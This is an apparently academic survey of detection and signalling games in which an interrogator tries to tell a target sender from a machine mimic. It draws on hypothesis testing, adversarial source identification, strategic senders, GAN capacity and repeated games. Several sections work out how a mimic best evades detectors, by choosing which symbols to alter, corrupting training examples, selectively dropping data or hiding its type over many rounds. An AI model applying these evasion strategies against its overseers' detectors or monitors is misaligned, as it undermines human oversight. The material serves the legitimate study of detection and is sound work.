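They word this as a requirement, but what their proof establishes is that a number of this order is always sufficient. The argument picks out the set of messages that one source sends more often than the other, by a margin of exactly $\delta$. The interrogator counts how many of the $n$ messages fall in that set and puts its cut-off halfway between the two expected counts. A standard bound on random fluctuations then limits each kind of error to $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. For $\delta = 0.1$, 600 samples are enough to bring the error down to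 5%. (The proof also treats the AUROC bound as a value that the best detector always attains. In the example the best AUROC for one symbol is 0.55, and the bound is 0.595. Correcting this changes the constants but not the formula.)

Far fewer samples can be enough. Suppose the target sender uses a password in one message out of ten, that the mimic never uses it, and that their messages are otherwise alike. The TV for one message is again 0.1. But a single password settles the matter, and 22 messages bring the average error below 5%, compared with about 270 symbols in the 60% and 50% example. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, prove bounds on both sides:

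$$1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2} \;\leq\; \mathrm{TV}_n \;\leq\; 1 - (1-\delta)^n$$

The password case reaches the upper bound exactly. With $\delta = 0.1$, the length needed for a 5% error is therefore always between 22 and 600. Wu and colleagues also cover a mimic that takes a share $\alpha$ of its material from the target sender's distribution. The sufficient length grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, so it rises from 600 to 2,400 when half the material is borrowed.

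The Hellinger divergence, $1 - \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$, is a better guide than TV to the number of samples needed. For independent samples, the sum in this formula for $n$ symbols is the $n$-th power of the sum for one, while TV has no such rule. The divergence is 0.051 in the password case and 0.0051 in the other, and this tenfold ratio is close to the actual ratio of the message lengths. Statisticians already knew that, for equal priors, the Hellinger divergence determines the necessary number of samples up to a constant factor. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends this result to unequal priors and unequal error targets.

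All of this assumes independent samples, which sentences in a text are not. In the extreme case, a sender that picks one symbol at random and then repeats it gives away no more in 530 symbols than in one. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for milder dependence. They divide the text into independent blocks, for instance by topic, and assume that within a block the expected value of the next sample is

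$$\rho \times (\text{average of the earlier samples}) + (1-\rho) \times (\text{its usual mean})$$

The samples behave as before when $\rho = 0$, and the past fully determines the expected value when $\rho = 1$. If block $j$ has $c_j$ samples and dependence $\rho_j$, the bound gains a term of order $\tfrac{1}{\delta}\sum_j (c_j - 1)\rho_j$, plus a cross term.

They conclude that detection remains possible for any $\delta$ above zero. That seems too strong, because the sum over blocks grows with the length of the text. With blocks of ten and $\rho = 0.1$, the sum is $0.09n$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the proof requires it to be below $0.05n$, so the bound does not guarantee detection, however long the text is. An interrogator might still succeed on such text, but guaranteeing this would require a different argument.

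### A mimic that may alter its messages

So far the mimic has had no chance to respond. Barni and Tondi give it one in their source identification game, which they set out in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014). They have camera forensics and spam filtering in mind, but the roles are those of the mimic games. The game goes as follows:

1. Both sources are memoryless: each symbol is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, $P$ for the target sender and $Q$ for the mimic.
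2. The mimic looks at the $n$ symbols its own source has produced and may alter them. The average alteration per symbol must not exceed a limit $L$. In the simplest case every changed symbol counts as 1, so $L$ is the share of symbols it may change.
3. The interrogator reads the result and looks only at how often each symbol occurs. It must keep its false-alarm rate, the probability of rejecting a genuine target sender, below $2^{-\lambda n}$ for some chosen $\lambda > 0$.
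4. The mimic wants to maximise the miss rate, the probability that the interrogator accepts it, and the interrogator wants to minimise it.

The interrogator has a dominant test, meaning one that is best whatever the mimic does, at least for long messages. It compares the observed frequencies $\hat P$ with the target sender's distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\hat P \,\|\, P) = \sum_a \hat P(a) \log \frac{\hat P(a)}{P(a)}$$

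and accepts if the divergence is below $\lambda$, less a correction that shrinks as the message grows. The test doesn't involve $Q$, so the interrogator needs no knowledge of the mimic. The mimic's best reply is to spend its allowance on bringing the frequencies as close to $P$ as it can.

Whether it succeeds depends on the earth mover distance between $Q$ and $P$. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the symbols, this distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. Suppose the mimic sends 1 and 2 equally often and the target sender sends 2 and 3 equally often. If the length of a move is the numerical difference between the symbols, the earth mover distance is 1. If every move has length 1, the mimic only needs to turn its 1s into 3s, and the distance is 0.5. With this second definition of length,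 the earth mover distance always equals the TV for one symbol.

Barni and Tondi call this distance the security margin. If $L$ is below it, the interrogator can make both error rates fall exponentially with length. If $L$ reaches it, no test can. Below the margin, and with $\lambda$ close to zero, the miss rate falls roughly as $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where the error exponent $\varepsilon$ is

$$\varepsilon = \min_{R:\ \mathrm{EMD}(R,P) \leq L} D(R \,\|\, Q)$$

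and EMD stands for the earth mover distance. The minimum picks out the easiest way for the mimic to get lucky: its source happens to produce frequencies $R$ from which it can afford to reach $P$.

In the example, the security margin is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. If the mimic can't change any symbols, its source would have to produce 60% ones by chance, and the exponent $\varepsilon$, in natural logarithms, is 0.0201. Setting $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ equal to 1% gives $n = 4.6/\varepsilon$, or about 230 symbols. If the mimic can change 5% of its symbols, its source needs to produce only 55% ones by chance, so the exponent drops to 0.0050 and the required length rises to about 920. If it can change 9%, the required length is about 23,000. At 10%, the mimic can turn enough zeros into ones to reach 60% on average, so no message is long enough.

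These asymptotic estimates are too optimistic at the message lengths they suggest. An exponent describes how fast an error eventually falls and leaves out any factor that changes more slowly. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, stress that exponents give no guarantee for a sample of a given size. The last column below uses the normal approximation to show the message length an interrogator with a simple cut-off on the share of ones would need to also keep false alarms at 5%.

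| Share of symbols the mimic may change | Exponent | Length for 1% misses, from the exponent | Length for 1% misses and 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.0201 | 230 | 390 |
| 5% | 0.0050 | 920 | 1,550 |
| 10% | 0 | none | none |

With 230 symbols and 5% false alarms, the interrogator would miss an unaltered mimic about 8% of the time, not 1%. Bruno and colleagues give bounds that do hold at every length. The simplest implies that no test can reach the targets in the first row with fewer than about 180 symbols. This bound is guaranteed, though it is well below 390.

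Their paper also covers an interrogator that requires false alarms to fall faster than $e^{-nD(Q\|P)}$, which is about $e^{-0.0204n}$ here. Its miss rate climbs towards 100% as messages get longer because, to avoid rejecting target senders, it accepts nearly every mimic as well.

### Why noise doesn't hide the source

The attack depends on the mimic choosing which symbols to change. If it instead flips each symbol at random with probability 10%, it changes as many symbols on average as the attack that defeats every interrogator. But half the flips turn ones into zeros, so the output still contains 50% ones, and the interrogator needs the same number of symbols as if the mimic had done nothing. Barni and Tondi use this comparison to distinguish security against an opponent who chooses the worst alteration from robustness to accidental noise. A detector that passes tests with random errors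 may therefore fail against a mimic that changes no more symbols but chooses which ones.

The mimic should still scatter its changes at random positions. If it altered only the beginning of each message, an interrogator that looked at the order of the symbols could catch it, even though the overall frequencies were right. When neither source has been tampered with, the interrogator loses nothing by looking only at frequencies, since the order of independent symbols carries no information. Once the mimic starts editing, an interrogator limited to frequencies can miss evidence in the order.

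### When the interrogator has to learn what is normal

A trained interrogator doesn't know $P$ and has only examples to learn from. Barni and Tondi also analyse a version in which both players know the target sender only from a training sequence whose length grows in proportion to the message. This helps the mimic, because the interrogator has to tolerate more variation. The security margin stays the same, however, so an interrogator that learns from examples can eventually catch the same mimics but needs longer messages to do so.

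The margin shrinks if the mimic can tamper with the examples. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) let the mimic either add fake examples or replace genuine ones, and they find that replacing is more effective. In the running example, adding one fake zero for every ten genuine symbols from the target sender lowers the share of ones from 60% to 54.5%. If the target sender produced 50% ones, adding fake ones at the same rate would raise the share to the same 54.5%. An interrogator that knows how many symbols are fake, but not which, cannot rule out either case, so it cannot safely reject a sender with 50% ones. The mimic can therefore hide without changing its messages if 9% of the examples are fake, or 5% if it can replace genuine examples.

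An opponent may also alter the target sender's messages, to get them rejected. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, show that the two allowances then add up, provided that the measure of change behaves like a distance. Altering 4% of the target sender's symbols and 6% of the mimic's is as bad for the interrogator as altering 10% of the mimic's. They also show that an attacker who knows neither source can pick at random among all the permitted patterns of change and still do optimally, as far as exponents go. The number of patterns grows only as a power of the message length, so a random pick is right often enough to leave the exponent unchanged. The loss can still be large in practice. For 920 binary symbols, their proof guarantees only that the random attacker's success rate is within a factor of about 850,000 of the best possible rate.

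The interrogator may need to know the mimic's allowance precisely. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which an adversary contaminates a share of the data under either hypothesis. The standard remedy is to cap how much any one symbol can count for or against a source. The paper constructs sources with three symbols for which a proportionally tiny increase in contamination multiplies the number of samples needed by a power of its former value. A test designed for slightly too little contamination can fail completely, with its two error rates adding up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. However, contamination smaller than roughly the Hellinger divergence between the sources makes almost no difference. An adversary that sees all the data before choosing what to corrupt is hardly stronger than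 one that has to decide in advance.

### What questions add

A reader of a finished text has to take $P$ and $Q$ as they are. An interrogator that asks questions can influence them, because each question has its own pair of answer distributions. Schnell expresses this by letting $\pi$ stand for a questioning strategy, a rule that picks each question in light of the answers so far. Each strategy produces one distribution over whole transcripts for a human and another for a machine, and the smallest error becomes

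$$\frac12\left(1 - \sup_\pi \mathrm{TV}(P^\pi, Q^\pi)\right)$$

where the supremum, sup, is the largest TV that any strategy can reach or approach.

Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number of answers the interrogator needs. Suppose the target sender says yes to one question 60% of the time and the mimic 50%, while for another question the rates are 90% and 50%. By the exponent estimate, reaching a 1% miss rate takes 230 answers to questions of the first kind and 13 to questions of the second. But the interrogator would need 13 different questions with a similar gap, because a sender asked the same question 13 times will probably just repeat itself. If a time limit allows only a few answers, the choice of questions may determine whether the interrogator can succeed.

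The copying argument from equilibrium theory implies that a mimic under questioning has to match the target sender's replies to every question. If it can, the largest TV across questions is zero and questioning doesn't help. An interrogator can expose a mimic that fails on even one topic, provided the interrogator finds that topic.

It is less clear how much the interrogator gains by adapting its questions to earlier answers. Adapting can't hurt, since the interrogator can ignore those answers when choosing questions. But *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods* (2008) proves that it doesn't improve the exponential error rate for telling apart two known channels (fixed rules that turn each input into a random output). *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* reports a similar result for a tester that can receive only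 limited information about each sample. In such settings the tester can work out a good plan beforehand and stick to it.

Conversation differs because the interrogator doesn't know which mimic it faces. Suppose there are ten equally likely mimic programs, each of which fails on a different question. Each program also gives a different reply to an opening question, and target senders give each of the ten replies equally often, so the first reply alone doesn't help tell mimics from targets. An interrogator that fixes its second question in advance has a one in ten chance of picking the question a mimic would fail, and it is right 55% of the time. An interrogator that chooses its second question after seeing the first reply can ask the one the matching program would fail, so it is always right.

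## Theory of capacity: vocabulary, channel and model size

Each of the ten mimic programs in the last example failed on one question. Whether a mimic must fail on some question depends on its capacity, which can mean the number of different messages a sender can write, how much information gets through when the channel is noisy or the sender is unwilling, how much evidence a sender holds, or how complex a behaviour an agent can learn. Raising one of these limits often leaves the others unchanged.

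### Counting messages

An alphabet of $k$ symbols gives $k^L$ messages of length $L$, so two symbols give eight messages of length three. If there are more types than messages, some types have to share a message, whatever the payoffs. Deori and Kulkarni (2022) point out in *Information Revelation Through Signalling* that a receiver can then reliably identify at most one type for each message in use. With ten equally common types and eight messages, the receiver is right at most 80% of the time.

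A game between a target sender and a mimic has only two types, so a single binary symbol can separate them if the payoffs allow it. But where the copying argument applies, the interrogator's accuracy stays at one half for every $k$ and $L$.

A larger vocabulary can still help indirectly. If only the target sender is allowed longer messages, it can send some that the mimic cannot forge. A large vocabulary also makes a password harder to guess. Suppose the target sender and the interrogator share a secret three-symbol binary string and the mimic guesses at random. The mimic succeeds one time in eight, and with equally common types the interrogator is right 94% of the time. With a ten-symbol string, the interrogator is right 99.95% of the time. In the mimic games, however, all players see the messages after each round, so a password would work only once.

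### What an unwilling sender lets through

Engineers usually calculate a channel's capacity on the assumption that the sender wants the receiver to understand. Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, drop that assumption. Their sender observes a sequence of $n$ symbols, drawn independently from an alphabet of $q$ symbols, and sends a report. The receiver wants to recover the sequence exactly. The sender's payoff depends on the true symbol and the recovered symbol at each position, averaged over the sequence. The game has a fixed order:

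1. The receiver commits to a decoding rule. The rule turns each possible report into a sequence or into an error, which the sender wants to avoid at any price.
2. The sender sees the true sequence and sends whichever report pays it most under that rule.
3. If several reports pay equally well, the receiver assumes that the sender will choose the worst one for the receiver.

In their first example $n = 1$, and the sender's payoffs are:

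| True symbol | Receiver recovers 0 | Receiver recovers 1 | Receiver recovers 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | -2 | -1 | 0 |

If the receiver decodes every report literally, the sender reports 0 as 1 and may report 1 as 2, so the receiver can count on recovering only the symbol 2. The receiver does better by committing to decode the report "1" as 2, because the sender then cannot make it decode any report as 1. A sender that sees 0 gets utility 0 from reporting it truthfully and -1 from having it decoded as 2, so it reports truthfully. The receiver then recovers both 0 and 2 but gives up recovering 1.

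The same idea works for sequences. The receiver picks a set of sequences such that the sender would lose by passing off any one of them as another, and it treats every other report as an error. Let $N_n$ be the size of the largest such set. Vora and Kulkarni prove that no decoding rule can guarantee the recovery of more than $N_n$ sequences, and they define the sender's *information extraction capacity* as

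$$\Xi = \lim_{n \to \infty} N_n^{1/n}$$

A capacity of 2 means that the number of recoverable sequences roughly doubles with every extra symbol. The maximum is $q$.

Longer blocks can let the receiver recover much more. In another of their examples, with three symbols, the sender gains 1 when a symbol passes for a lower one and loses 4 when it passes for a higher one. With a single symbol, every pair allows a profitable lie, so the receiver can recover only one of the three. With blocks of three, the receiver can announce that it will accept only reports containing each symbol exactly once. The sender then can't lower one symbol without raising another. Its best lie lowers two symbols and raises one, for $1 + 1 - 4 = -2$, so it reports all six arrangements truthfully. In longer blocks the receiver demands equal numbers of each symbol, and the capacity reaches 3, the maximum.

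This capacity is a growth rate, so it can be high even when the receiver recovers only a small fraction of the possible sequences. With blocks of 30, the equal-numbers rule covers about 5.6 trillion of the 206 trillion possible sequences, or 2.7%.

Noise adds a second limit, the channel's *zero-error capacity*, which is the corresponding growth rate for the number of inputs that the receiver can never confuse with one another. Vora and Kulkarni show that the achievable rate is the smaller of the two capacities. The receiver can't recover more sequences than the sender will report truthfully, or more than it can distinguish through the channel. To reach the smaller capacity, the receiver assigns each sequence in its chosen set a different input from a group that it can never confuse. The sender has no reason to depart from this code, because misreporting any of those sequences would lower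 its payoff.

The sender in the table has a capacity of 2, and a perfect three-symbol channel doesn't raise it. The sender in the block example has a capacity of 3, but if the channel sometimes swaps 1 and 2, the rate falls to 2. A better channel therefore helps only when noise limits the rate more than the sender does.

### Batches of target senders and mimics

This connects to the mimic games when an operator runs many accounts, some belonging to people and some to bots, and must report which are which. The operator gains $a$ when a bot passes for a person and loses $b$ when a person passes for a bot. *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2023) studies two-symbol problems of this form and allows the receiver a chance of error that vanishes as the batch grows.

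Reliable recovery is possible only if $b > a$. The receiver can insist that a report contain the expected share of people. To pass off a bot as a person, the operator must then also mislabel a person as a bot, which changes its payoff by $a - b$. If $b \leq a$, every decoding rule fails. As the batch grows, the probability that the receiver mislabels more than a small share of the accounts tends to 100%. (At $b = a$ this depends on the pessimistic treatment of ties, because the operator is indifferent between the truth and a swap.)

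Even when $b > a$, the receiver must limit how many different reports it accepts. Suppose 10% of the accounts belong to people and $b = 2a$. A report that labels 20% of the accounts as people is worth sending even if it mislabels every real person, because the gain of $0.2a$ offsets the loss of $0.1b$. Vora and Kulkarni prove that in this case the error probability tends to 100% if the receiver accepts more than about $2^{0.72n}$ reports, although the channel could carry $2^n$.

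This method needs one sender with many independent facts to report. A mimic reports only one fact, its own type, even if it writes a thousand symbols. Because it has no second label to trade off against the first, it gains from lying at any message length. Longer messages from a single sender help the interrogator through the statistical differences discussed earlier, but they don't give the sender more reason to be truthful.

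### When the sender commits first

Deori and Kulkarni reverse the order of play. Their sender first announces a plan that assigns a message to each type. The receiver sees the plan and interprets the messages to identify as many types as it can. If several interpretations do equally well, the sender assumes the receiver will use the one that is worst for the sender's type. A plan is an equilibrium if no other plan would improve this worst case for any type.

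They define *informativeness* as the smallest number of types that the receiver identifies in any equilibrium. The payoffs alone determine this number. Types can share a message in equilibrium only if none of them would lose by being mistaken for any other type in the group. Informativeness is the smallest number of such groups that together include every type.

Full separation is always an equilibrium under this definition. The receiver may correctly identify a type that shares a message, so no plan can guarantee that type more than its payoff from correct identification. Sending a message of its own guarantees that payoff. A pooling equilibrium also exists if informativeness is 1, and every equilibrium is separating if informativeness equals the number of types. According to the paper's introduction, an informativeness of 1 leaves only pooling equilibria, but the paper's own theorem contradicts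 this. The theorem also gives a semi-separating equilibrium whenever informativeness is below the number of types, but this needs at least three types, because a plan without randomness either separates two types or pools them.

For a target sender and a mimic, informativeness is 2. The target sender would lose by being mistaken for the mimic, so the two can't share a message, and every equilibrium separates them. The apparent conflict with the copying argument comes from the definition used here, under which the receiver sees the mimic's new plan and adjusts, so the mimic cannot switch to the target sender's message unnoticed. The mimic also expects the receiver to resolve any tie against it, so it sees no benefit in pooling.

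That pessimism is hard to justify when target senders are common. Deori and Kulkarni's receiver counts the types it identifies, regardless of how common each type is. If 90% of senders were target senders, an interrogator rewarded for accuracy would accept a pooled message, and the mimic would gain. In the mimic games, also, no sender announces a plan, and a mimic can change its messages before the interrogator's classifier adapts. The guarantee of separation therefore doesn't apply to these games.

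In these models, the number of types the receiver can identify depends heavily on who commits first. If the receiver commits first and sees a single symbol, it can recover only one of the two types, because the mimic gains by passing for the target sender. Deori and Kulkarni prove that, for single symbols, the receiver never identifies fewer types by moving second. In one of their examples, three types are arranged in a circle, and each wants to pass for the next but would lose by passing for the previous one. The receiver identifies all three if it moves second, but can be sure of only one if it moves first. However, if the sender in this example may randomise, no equilibrium exists. The sender can get as close as it likes to an average payoff of 1/3, but a strategy designed to reach exactly 1/3 would change the receiver's best response and lower the payoff.

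### How much evidence a sender holds

A sender may have to support its claim with data that it can't invent. Gao (2024), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a sender who has a large set of genuine observations and may show only some of them. The sender wants to make the best possible impression, and the receiver doesn't know how many observations the sender has.

In Gao's example the observations are the results of a rain-forecasting program, which may be of high or low quality. Correct forecasts of a dry day make up 60% of a high-quality program's results and 40% of a low-quality program's. Suppose the sender has 300 results from a low-quality program:

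| Forecast and weather | All results | Dropped | Shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry forecast, dry day | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Rain forecast, rainy day | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Rain forecast, dry day | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Dry forecast, rainy day | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The 200 results it shows have exactly the frequencies of a high-quality program. The frequencies therefore can't expose the sender, but the imitation has used up a third of its data. In general, if $f_H$ and $f_L$ are the distributions of results for high and low quality, imitation takes

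$$r = \max_d \frac{f_H(d)}{f_L(d)}$$

times as much data as the sender wants to show. Here $r = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Only the result with the largest ratio matters, and the receiver would learn just as much if the sender reported all the other results as a single category.

The size of the dataset is now evidence of quality. Suppose both qualities are equally likely, and the amount of data varies between zero and some maximum, with middling amounts the most common. A dataset with high-quality frequencies and at least two thirds of the maximum size proves high quality, because a low-quality sender would need at least the maximum to imitate it. At half the maximum size, the probability of high quality is 57%. Below a third it is 31%, less than the prior of 50%, even though the data look exactly as a high-quality program's should. Honest senders with little data are doubted because a low-quality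 sender who started with more could have produced the same dataset.

More data thus helps both a target sender to prove its type and a mimic to imitate it. Pooling is possible because the receiver is uncertain how much data the sender has. Gao shows that pooling disappears as this uncertainty does, since a receiver that knows how much data there should be will notice what is missing. A receiver that expects senders to have more data is also more sceptical of any given dataset.

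Selection is also powerful for the mimic in the statistical examples, where the target sender wrote 60% ones and the mimic 50%. A mimic that produces 120 symbols, 60 of each kind, can drop 20 zeros and match the target's frequencies exactly without altering any of the 100 symbols it sends. An interrogator would have reason to suspect this only if it knew that the mimic had produced 120.

### How large a mimic has to be

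Model capacity limits what an agent can do with the messages available to it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described an extreme case, a machine that works entirely from a lookup table. Its programmers fix the length of the test in advance and store every sensible conversation that fits. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next reply in it. The table is finite because the test has a fixed length and the alphabet is finite. Block concluded that a machine could pass any such test without being intelligent. By the same argument, no test of fixed length in the signalling game can exclude every finite mimic.

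Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replied that the table grows exponentially with the length of the test. If the interrogator can choose among 1,000 sensible questions at each turn, the machine needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and $10^{30}$ for the tenth. For the 27th turn it needs $10^{81}$, more than the estimated $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A machine that passes a long enough test with unpredictable questions is therefore almost certainly not working from a table. Shieber compared this to an interactive proof in computer science, in which random questions can convince a verifier of a fact with negligible chance of error.

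Both arguments seem right, because Block's concerns what is logically possible and Shieber's concerns what could physically exist. But the exponential growth applies to tables, and a program can be far smaller if the target sender's replies follow rules. A table of all sums of two five-digit numbers needs about eight billion entries, while a program that adds needs a few lines. The capacity a mimic needs therefore depends on how far it can compress the target sender's behaviour. It also depends on how varied the interrogator's questions are, since a mimic needs only 20 good answers if the interrogator always asks the same 20 questions.

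### How large the interrogator has to be

An interrogator also has limited capacity, so two very different sources can look the same to it. The best-known result concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network learns to produce images or other data that a discriminator network cannot tell from real examples. The generator corresponds to the mimic, the discriminator to the interrogator, and the real data to the target sender.

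Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*, consider discriminators with $p$ adjustable parameters. They show that a generator can fool all of them by memorising a random list of $m$ real examples and reproducing one at random each time, where

$$m \geq C\,\frac{p}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{\Lambda p}{\epsilon}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply a discriminator's output can change with its parameters. With high probability over the choice of list, every discriminator of this size accepts real examples at a rate at most $\epsilon$ above its rate for items from the list. If the types are equally common and $\epsilon = 0.1$, such a discriminator's accuracy is at most 55%.

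The proof relies on random sampling, as opinion polls do. For any one discriminator, the chance that its acceptance rate on $m$ random examples differs from its rate on the full distribution by more than $\epsilon$ falls exponentially in $m\epsilon^2$. A finite collection of about $(\Lambda p/\epsilon)^p$ discriminators approximates the infinite set closely enough for this purpose. A list of random examples slightly longer than $p/\epsilon^2$ times a logarithm is therefore representative for all discriminators at once.

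The two sources can still be almost completely different. If the target sender hardly ever repeats itself, nearly all of its messages are missing from the list, and the total variation distance is close to 1. An interrogator large enough to store the list could accept exactly the messages not on it and would almost always be right. Longer training cannot help an interrogator that is too small, because the bound covers every setting of the parameters.

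Asking more questions makes such a mimic's task harder than adding parameters to the interrogator does. Doubling the interrogator's parameters roughly doubles the list that the bound requires. But a mimic that relies on memorised replies needs suitable ones for every possible course of the conversation, so each extra turn multiplies the number it needs, as in Block's table.

Reading many messages together can also expose a short list, because some messages will repeat. With a list of ten million items, there is an even chance of a repeat within about 3,700 messages. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2018), in *Do GANs Learn the Distribution?*, used this idea to test trained image generators. They drew batches of images, had a program pick out the most similar pairs and checked those pairs by eye. For one common design trained on photographs of faces, a batch of about 400 had at least an even chance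 of containing near-duplicates. This suggests that the generator produced only about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of photographs in its training set. The weakness therefore appears in real systems as well as in the proof, although the test doesn't establish that the discriminator's size caused it.

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, showed that the problem is avoidable in some cases. A memorising generator must be able to output only the items on a fixed list, and many families of generators can't. For several such families, including mixtures of bell curves and certain invertible neural networks, they designed discriminators of moderate size that fail to distinguish generated data from real data only if the generator's whole distribution is close to the real one. An interrogator with limited capacity can therefore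 be sufficient if it is designed for the mimics it will face. Leni and colleagues' experiments examine the role of capacity directly by varying the number of hidden units in each player's network.

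## Theory of repeated play: how much is revealed over many rounds

A sender that will face the same interrogator again has to consider later verdicts as well as the current one. If it acts on its private information now, the interrogator can infer some of that information from the move and use it in every later round. In a single-round game, revealing information this way does not hurt the sender, because the game ends before the interrogator can respond.

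Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much information such a player should use. According to Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, they did so in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out their basic model:

1. Chance picks a type, A or B, with probability $p$ for A. Only the informed player learns the type, which stays fixed for the whole game.
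2. In every round the informed player picks a row of a payoff table while its opponent picks a column. Each type has its own table.
3. Both players then see the row and the column, but the opponent doesn't see the payoff.
4. Whatever the informed player gains, the opponent loses. Both care about their average payoff over a very long run.

The opponent corresponds to the interrogator. The players' interests conflict more here than in the mimic games, because both types of informed player want the opponent to do badly.

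### Two games that differ only in sign

In the first game the two types are equally likely and the tables are

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The informed player scores only when it plays Top against Left as type A, or Bottom against Right as type B. If it always plays the row that matches its type, it earns 1/2 on average in the first round, but that move reveals its type. The opponent then plays Right against A and Left against B, and the informed player earns nothing in later rounds. If it instead ignores its type and tosses a coin to choose a row, it earns 1/4 on average in every round, which gives a higher total over three or more rounds.

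If each 1 is changed to −1, tossing a coin loses 1/4 per round. Playing Bottom as type A and Top as type B again reveals the type on the first move, but it never loses anything because the opponent cannot exploit that information.

### The concave envelope

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases. Let $u(p)$ be the value of a single round in which the informed player must ignore its type. The payoffs in that round are the average of the two tables, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. In the first game, playing Top with probability $x$ earns $px$ against Left and $(1-p)(1-x)$ against Right. These are equal at $x = 1-p$, so $u(p) = p(1-p)$. In the second game, where the signs are reversed, $u(p) = -p(1-p)$.

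The informed player can earn $u(p)$ in every round by revealing nothing. It can also reveal something first, which moves the opponent's belief, and then earn the value of $u$ at the new belief. The best average it can reach this way is $\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)$, where $\mathrm{cav}\,u$, the concave envelope of $u$, is the lowest concave function that never falls below $u$. The theorem is that the long-run value of the game equals $\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)$, meaning that the informed player can guarantee that much and the opponent can prevent it from getting more.

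The function $p(1-p)$ is concave, so it is its own envelope, and the informed player should never use its information, which is pooling. The function $-p(1-p)$ is convex and equals zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so its envelope is the flat line at zero. The informed player gets this value by revealing its type immediately, which is separation.

The theorem also covers a game in which the opponent only has to name the type and the informed player earns 1 for each wrong answer. Without information, the opponent names the likelier type, so $u(p) = \min\{p, 1-p\}$. This function is concave, so the informed player should reveal nothing, however long the game lasts. Revealing something helps only if behaving the same way whatever its type would itself lower the informed player's payoff, as it does when the signs of the payoffs are reversed.

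### Revealing part of the information

In some games the best plan lies between these extremes. Renault's example again has equally likely types, but the opponent has a third column:

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the informed player reveals its type, the opponent holds that player's payoff to zero by playing the middle column against A and the left column against B. If the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent still holds the payoff to zero by playing the third column, where payoffs average zero in both rows.

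The informed player can earn an average of 1 per round by choosing a row once and repeating it forever. Type A chooses Top with probability 3/4 and type B chooses Top with probability 1/4. The opponent's probability of A therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4 after Top and falls to 1/4 after Bottom. At a belief of 3/4, the average payoffs from Top against the three columns are 3, 1 and 1, so the informed player gets at least 1. The middle column is the best reply to a known A, but while it gives a real A nothing, it gives 4 to a B that has imitated A. If p is the probability of A, then $u(p) = \min\{4p,\ 4-4p,\ |4p-2|\}$. This function has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and drops to zero between them, while its concave envelope stays at 1 from one peak to the other.

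The informed player can produce any split of this kind, provided that the new beliefs average out to the old one. Suppose it wants the opponent to reach belief $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, where $\sum_s \lambda_s p_s = p$. It sends signal $s$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_s\, p_s}{p} \ \text{ as type A}, \qquad \frac{\lambda_s (1-p_s)}{1-p} \ \text{ as type B}$$

and Bayes' rule does the rest. With $\lambda_s = 1/2$, $p_s = 3/4$ and $p = 1/2$, the first formula gives the 3/4 used above. The semi-separating equilibrium described at the beginning was also a split. It moved a prior of 0.3 to 1/2 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4.

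### How fast beliefs can move

The other half of the theorem, that the informed player can't do better, depends on a limit to how much beliefs can move. Let $p_t$ be the opponent's belief after $t$ rounds. On average, the next belief equals the current one, since an opponent that expected to become more suspicious should already be more suspicious. It follows that the expected squared changes add up to at most

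$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2 \;\leq\; p(1-p)$$

For $p = 1/2$ the limit is 1/4, so the expected number of rounds in which the belief moves by 0.1 or more is at most 25, however many rounds are played.

The informed player gains from its information in a given round only as far as its move depends on its type, and to that extent the move also shifts the belief. Since the belief can't keep shifting, in most rounds of a long game the informed player must behave almost as if it didn't know its type. With two types and no payoff larger than $M$ in size, its average over $T$ rounds is at most

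$$\mathrm{cav}\,u(p) + \frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

In the first game this is $1/4 + 1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000. A simple plan is to toss a coin in every round before the last and use the information only in the last round, when revealing it can't affect later play. Over 100 rounds, this plan earns 0.2525 per round. Renault also notes that the value of the game never rises as the number of rounds increases.

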